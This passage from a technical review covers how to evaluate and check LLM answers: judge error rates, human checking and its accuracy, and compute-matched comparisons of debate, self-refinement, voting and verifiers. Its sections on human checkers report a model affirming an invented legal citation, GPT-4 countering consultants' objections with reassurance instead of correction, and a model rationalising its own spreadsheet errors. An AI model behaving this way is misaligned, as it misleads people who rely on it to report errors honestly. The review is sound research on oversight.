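| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
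| Correction formula, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, with a sensitivity + specificity − 1 of 0.09, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. Using separate error rates for each model's answers removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction of the difference between the two models right but overstated its size. Another model from the Gemma family, used as the judge, was also much worse on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's, so sharing a model family doesn't alone explain the gap in the judge's accuracy.

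Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each model and the difference between models. A large difference is a clear warning against using shared error rates, but a small one doesn't guarantee that they are safe to use. On maths questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference was not statistically significant, shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. Separate labels double the cost of comparing two models, but people need them to trust the comparison.

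### Which answers should a person read?

A random sample shows how many answers are ungrounded but not which ones. To catch individual errors, a system can send some of its answers to a person before anyone uses them. Reading an answer is worthwhile when

chance of an error × cost of the error × chance that the reader catches it > cost of reading

Suppose it costs $2 to have a person check an answer, and the checker catches 80% of errors. If a mistake in a travel guide costs $20, checking is worth the money only for answers with more than a 12.5% chance of being wrong. If a mistake about a drug dose costs $20,000, that threshold falls to about one in 8,000, which in practice means checking every answer.

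The chance of an error is usually estimated from the judge's own uncertainty. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes how to turn a judge's score into a range that should contain the human score about 90% of the time. The method, conformal prediction, uses the probabilities behind a single verdict. People probably don't need to check a score with a narrow range, such as 4 to 5 out of 5, but they probably should check one with a range of 2 to 5.

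Routing of this kind misses errors that look certain. For example, a model might answer 1,000 questions and get 150 wrong, and on 100 of those it might give the same wrong answer each time it is asked. A sampling check that catches none of these consistent errors but 80% of the other 50 finds 40 errors. If it also flags 10% of the 850 right answers, people have 125 answers to read. Even if they correct all 40 errors, accuracy rises only from 85% to 89%, and the other 110 wrong answers reach users unchecked.

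As with a panel of judges, people should also read a random sample of the answers that passed, to measure how many errors the routing misses. Here about 13 of every 100 would be wrong. A third of the answers routed to people are wrong, compared with 15% of all answers, so using only their labels would make the generator's error rate look about twice as high as it is. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* warns of a similar bias in comparisons between models when a judge abstains on cases that are difficult for it.

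### How accurate are human checkers?

All of these calculations assume the human labels are correct. Suppose the people who label the sample catch 90% of ungrounded answers and wrongly reject 5% of grounded ones. If the true rate of ungrounded answers is 14.3%, they would report 17.1%, and prediction-powered inference would reproduce their figure.

How much people agree depends on what they are judging. When Yang and colleagues had three experts group 1,000 deliberately similar answers by quality, their agreement beyond chance was 0.64, where 1 is perfect. The 151 people who rated chatbot behaviour for Contreras agreed much less about any single reply, with values of 0.18 to 0.43. Neither task was about grounding, where a source gives people something definite to compare an answer with. But reading sources takes time, and a checker in a hurry may skip it. Two students spent about ten hours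 on some 120 HalluHard claims.

SAFE and crowd workers agreed on 72% of about 16,000 claims in biographies. Wei and colleagues checked 100 of the disagreements themselves, siding with SAFE in 76 and with the crowd workers in 19. SAFE was also about twenty times cheaper.

This is good evidence against relying on a single crowd worker's label, but it doesn't show that SAFE is better than an expert. The crowd workers were not specialists, and they checked the claims against Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the web. Nobody re-examined the 72% of claims on which SAFE and the workers agreed, so any mistakes they shared went unnoticed. The claims were also about people's lives, which made them much easier to look up than the details of a legal case or a medical guideline.

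### When a model's explanation misleads the checker

People check claims faster with a model's help, but they tend to repeat its mistakes. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 crowd workers judge whether claims were true using either ChatGPT's explanations or search results. Those who read explanations were faster and about as accurate, but they tended to believe explanations that were wrong. Showing people arguments for both sides reduced this over-reliance, though it did not make them significantly more accurate than search results did. Adding explanations to search results brought no further benefit.

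Professional experience doesn't necessarily protect people from being persuaded by a model's wrong answers. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader* (2025), Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues studied management consultants who used GPT-4 on a business problem. When consultants checked facts or objected to the output, the model often produced further arguments and reassurance instead of a correction. The study is qualitative and concerns a 2023 model, but it suggests that people shouldn't try to resolve doubts about an answer by debating with the model that produced it.

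In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York court case, a lawyer filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it had replied that it was. The judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000. Courts have since dealt with many more such filings. Looking up each citation in a legal database would have exposed the invented cases, but it takes longer to notice that a real case doesn't support the argument.

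Researchers can also trust a model's verdict too readily. Shankar and colleagues recall a preprint that claimed GPT-4 could ace MIT's electrical engineering and computer science exams. Critics refuted it within hours, partly because GPT-4 had graded its own answers.

Models can also help people check better by pointing to specific faults. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, found that people noticed more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to criticise code. It found more bugs than paid reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

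A critique of this kind gives the checker something to test, such as a line of code or a sentence in a source, while a fluent explanation of why an answer is right mostly leads the checker to agree.

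## Which method gains most for the same computing cost?

With the same amount of computing, asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer usually works at least as well as self-refinement or a debate between models. But most of the evidence comes from maths and multiple-choice questions, and a system can't simply count matching answers when each one is a page of prose.

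### What a fair comparison keeps equal

Published gains are often misleading because they come from comparing a loop of several model calls with a single call. Three rounds of Self-Refine take seven calls, one for the draft and two per round for a criticism and a rewrite. If the final answer is better, the criticism may have helped, or the extra computing may have been enough. Researchers can find out by comparing Self-Refine with self-consistency, or majority voting, which uses the same number of calls to generate seven independent answers and keeps the most common one.

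A fair comparison needs four things:

- Equal cost, in calls or tokens.
- Equal access to sources, which Haque and colleagues' comparison lacked.
- Equal coverage, because a method can raise factual precision by deleting claims.
- A grader unrelated to the system.

Whether two methods use the same amount of computing depends on what is counted. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) matched debate and voting on the number of answers, and the two methods generated almost the same number of tokens. But debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because each model read the others' answers, and it took 1.6 times as long.

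None of the comparisons below clearly meets all four conditions for long factual answers.

### Debate against voting

In a debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. The system then takes a vote. Huang and colleagues found in their main experiments that accuracy fell when models corrected themselves unaided. They also tested debate, using three copies of GPT-3.5 on the full GSM8K test of 1,319 school maths problems.

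| Answers generated | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% (one round) |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% (two rounds) |

A single answer scored 76.7%. The original study of debate compared debate with a vote over three answers, which makes debate look slightly better. When both methods used nine answers, voting solved nearly 70 more problems than debate.

Ferreira and colleagues repeated the comparison with 23 open models. They compared three agents answering over three rounds with nine independent samples. The figures are average percentages.

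| Task | One answer | Debate | Nine samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Academic multiple choice (MMLU) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Everyday multiple choice (CommonSenseQA) | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Biographies | 54.6 | 55.6 | 64.6 |

Debate clearly beat a single answer on three of the first four tasks, but it never clearly beat voting. Almost all of its benefit came from the first exchange of answers. Across 80 teams of different models, debate scored about one point below a vote among the same models.

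The biography result is the closest to ordinary hallucination, but it needs careful interpretation. The score is the share of claims that a reference article supports, leaving out claims the article neither supports nor contradicts, so it doesn't measure how much a biography covers. Biographies also have no single final answer to count across the nine texts, so the result depends on how the researchers turned those texts into one score.

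An unfair test can also make debate look worse than it is. Ferreira and colleagues found that long debates had silently overflowed the models' context windows. Debate scored 1.8 points below voting before they corrected this, and level with it afterwards.

*Debate or Vote* (2025) also found that voting mostly matched debate across seven benchmarks. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion when the methods generated the same number of tokens, though debate still beat a single model given more room to reason. One exception is *MADIAVE* (2025), which reports 87.9% for debate and 86.7% for voting on inferring unstated product attributes. Each method made ten calls to GPT-4o, but debate used more input text in each call.

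### Rewriting against voting

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) is the most careful comparison of self-refinement with voting. Mirzaei ran models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions from each of two maths tests. He generated 16 independent answers to each question, then repeatedly drew smaller groups from them to measure how accurate voting was at different token counts. This let him compare each method with voting that used the same number of generated tokens.

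In 36 comparisons, no method was reliably better than voting. In ten of them, the method was reliably worse, and all ten involved the model inspecting its own output. Only two of these ten results remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but all 18 comparisons that involved self-inspection scored below voting, which is hard to explain by chance. At 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion (in which the model reflects on its mistakes and tries again) still scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below voting.

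Mirzaei separated the effect of the model's judgement from that of the extra computing. The model wrote eight answers and picked the best, and its choice was compared with the most common answer among the eight. With the smallest model, the most common answer scored 8.0 points higher on one test and 11.3 on the other. With the largest, the gaps were 2.0 and 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Choosing among answers may therefore become worthwhile in stronger models, but these results don't show the same improvement for rewriting.

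Reflexion normally retries only when the model marks its own answer as wrong. The smallest model marked every answer as correct, so Reflexion never retried. It scored well for the computing it used because it was generating only one answer per question. Anyone testing a loop should therefore record how often it changes an answer.

*CoRefine* (2026) reports better results when the model's confidence determines when refinement stops. On one set of hard competition problems, this method scored 11.7 points above a vote over 20 answers, with almost the same number of tokens. On another set, it scored 90.0% against the vote's 90.6% but used about 80% fewer tokens. These are the developers' own results on maths problems, but they fit Wu and colleagues' finding that deciding separately for each answer when to stop works much better than using a fixed number of rounds.

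### Solving or verifying?

A system can also spend its budget on checking several solutions and returning the one with the highest score. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, worked out when this beats voting. If writing a solution costs 1 unit and a check costs λ units, then S solutions with V checks each cost

S × (1 + λV)

The trained verifier wrote checks up to twice as long as a solution, so λ = 2. Four solutions with 32 checks each therefore take 4 × (1 + 32 × 2) = 260 units of compute, enough to generate 260 solutions and take a vote.

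The verifier matched voting with a quarter as many solutions, but that comparison leaves out the computing used to check them. The table includes it and shows how much more computing verification needed than voting to reach voting's best result.

| Model and test | To match voting | To beat voting | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, competition maths | 8 times | 128 times | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harder maths (AIME 2024) | 16 times | 256 times | Nearly double |
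| Qwen 2.5 7B, competition maths | 64 times | 512 times | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, competition maths | 4 times | 64 times | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times | 2.5% |

The methods in the first three rows use verifiers trained for the job, and those in the other two use the models as they are. On science questions, Llama 3.3 70B needed 256 times as much computing to improve on voting by 2.5%.

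Verification eventually outperforms voting as the number of solutions grows, because voting can return only the most common answer, while a good verifier can pick out a right answer that appears only once. On competition maths, voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions. The potential gain from verification may be large. When Kwok and colleagues pooled attempts from the whole Terminal-Bench leaderboard, 98.9% of the tasks had at least one successful attempt.

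The computing budget at which checking becomes worthwhile depends on the verifier. A trained verifier needed up to 16 times less computing than a prompted one to reach the same accuracy, so better verifiers could lower that budget. Singhi and colleagues also found that, as the budget grows, the number of solutions should increase faster than the number of checks per solution. According to their fitted curves, a system with ten times the budget should generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.5 times as often.

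### Which model should do the checking?

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared models that checked their own answers, those of relatives and those of other model families. They used 37 models and nine benchmarks, from logic puzzles to questions about social science. For each pair they calculated

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

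This estimates how much accuracy would rise if the system kept generating answers until the verifier accepted one. A verifier's accuracy alone isn't enough. In an invented example, two verifiers each check 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 630 | 693 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 90 | 153 |
| Correct verdicts | 84% | 84% |
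| Accepted answers that are right | 87.5% | 81.9% |
| Verifier gain | 17.5 points | 11.9 points |

A verifier can be as accurate as another but less useful because it accepts too many wrong answers. Models tended to accept wrong answers from themselves and from closely related models. The more similar a verifier's own solutions were to those of the model it checked, the more wrong answers it accepted. On average, checking by a model from another family brought the largest gains and self-checking the smallest.

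Training models to reason made them better at checking answers from other model families but reduced how much they gained from checking their own. One likely reason is that they already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

The study compares verifiers with each other, but not with voting that uses the same amount of compute. It can help a designer choose a verifier, but it doesn't show that running one is better than using the same compute to generate more answers.

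### Where one commercial system's gains came from

In *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, Dastidar (2026) separates the effect of a verification loop from that of the system around it. He founded Leni, a company that sells an AI business analyst, and the study evaluates his own product. The clearest results come from 400 spreadsheet tasks, each counted as solved only if every cell in the answer area is right.

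The loop has four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 edits the workbook.
2. The spreadsheet program LibreOffice recalculates every formula.
3. A small model trained for the purpose, with about 4 billion parameters, compares the calculated values with the request.
4. If it finds a discrepancy, Claude fixes the workbook and the small model checks it again, for at most two rounds.

The software library that Claude uses to write formulas doesn't calculate them, so Claude can write a formula that looks right without seeing that its value is wrong. Recalculating the formulas in LibreOffice gives Claude new information, as a search does for a factual claim.

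| System | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 80.25% |
| With prompts and scaffolding (the tools and program around the model) | 89.75% |
| With the verification loop as well | 91.25% |

Scaffolding accounts for 9.5 of the 11 points and the loop for 1.5, or six rescued tasks. The 9.5 figure is less certain because the result for Claude alone comes from a public leaderboard, where the model had a three-line prompt. The scaffolding stage also includes some self-validation, so part of its gain may come from checking without an outside signal.

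The loop ran on 397 tasks, 40 of which had wrong workbooks. It flagged eight of the 40, a sensitivity of only 20%, and Claude repaired six. It raised no false alarms on the 357 correct workbooks. The sensitivity was low even though the recalculated values were available, and an outside signal is of little use if the model comparing it with the answer misses the discrepancy. If the loop had flagged all 40 and Claude had repaired the same proportion, the gain would have been 30 tasks, or 7.5 points.

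The table has no separate line for the specialist models, but one test gives some indication of what the spreadsheet checker added. When Claude took over comparing the values from the checker, the loop rescued two tasks instead of six. Dastidar suggests that Claude tended to rationalise cells it had just written. But he didn't try a large model from another developer, so the difference could come as much from the small model's special training as from its independence. The result also comes from a single internal run.

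On GAIA, a set of long tasks that require tools, the base model solved about 60%. Splitting the work between a planner and executors raised this to about 70%, choosing a model for each step raised it to about 74%, and the complete system with its verification loop reached 75.2%. Every figure except the last is an internal estimate, so the loop's share of the gain is uncertain.

A third test, which is closer to hallucination, has 100 questions with invented premises, such as a method that doesn't exist. A small trained model first splits each question into claims and classifies them without any outside source. Opus 4.6 correctly rejected 97% of the premises with this step and 87% without it. When the large model did the classifying instead, the score fell by 4 to 5 points. Three LLM judges, one of them a Claude model, marked the answers.

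Dastidar acknowledges that he didn't compare the loop with repeated sampling that used the same number of tokens. The study shows where this product's gains probably came from, but not whether the loop was the best use of the money.

### How far do the results apply to factual claims?

All the results from Mirzaei, *CoRefine* and Huang and colleagues' debate test come from maths problems, as do most of the results from Singhi and colleagues. Dastidar's clearest results come from spreadsheets. In all these cases, a program can compare the final answer with a known one.

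Results for verifiers in maths probably overstate how much verification helps with factual claims when there is no source to check against. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from verification in maths and logic than in commonsense, science and social science questions. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving it, but checking who wrote a letter takes much the same knowledge as naming the writer.

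Voting can work for short factual questions, but if the model gives the same false date in most of its answers, that date will win the vote, however many samples the system takes.

Self-refinement probably works poorly on factual recall too, because a model that can't find its own errors in arithmetic is unlikely to do better with facts it has to recall. A verifier from another model family should also keep its advantage there, though its size may differ, since Lu and colleagues included knowledge questions.

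### A budget for an answer with 20 claims

Suppose a model writes an answer containing 20 claims, and the system must return a revised version. Every method then needs one call for the draft and one for the final rewrite. The other calls depend on the method:

- One round of self-refinement adds one call for the criticism, making 3 in total.
- Factored verification questions add one call to write the questions and 20 to answer them, making 23. Comparing each answer with its claim in a separate prompt adds 20 more, making 43.
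- Ten-sample checking adds one call to split the draft into claims, 10 for fresh answers and 200 to compare each claim with each sample, making 213.
- Search-backed checking adds one call to split the draft, 20 to write queries and 20 to judge the results, making 43 calls and 20 searches. With five searches per claim, it takes 123 calls and 100 searches.

Calls vary widely in size, so the table also includes estimated token counts. These are based on 500 tokens for each draft, rewrite, fresh answer or search passage, 300 for each criticism, and 20 for each claim, question, query, short answer or search verdict. Labels such as "yes" and "no" count as one token. In the version with five searches, the model rereads the earlier passages before writing each new query. The estimates exclude prompt instructions.

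| Method | Model calls | Searches | Tokens written | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-refinement, one round | 3 | 0 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Factored questions | 23 | 0 | 1,800 | 2,200 |
| Factored questions with separate comparisons | 43 | 0 | 1,800 | 3,400 |
| Ten-sample checking | 213 | 0 | 6,600 | 105,000 |
| One search per claim | 43 | 20 | 2,200 | 12,000 |
| Five searches per claim | 123 | 100 | 3,800 | 154,000 |

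Compared with one search per claim, ten-sample checking uses far more of every resource except searches, yet it brings in no outside information. The 200 comparisons account for most of that computing. Using one prompt per sample to compare all 20 claims would reduce the total to 23 calls and about 10,000 tokens read, though the labels might become less accurate.

Factored questions with separate comparisons take 43 model calls, the same number as one search per claim. Searching uses more than three times as many input tokens and adds the cost of 20 searches, but it can correct a falsehood that the model would repeat in every answer.

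Using search to check only the five most doubtful claims would take 13 calls and 5 searches, if the call that splits the draft into claims also picks those five. This would miss any false claim to which the model assigns high confidence.
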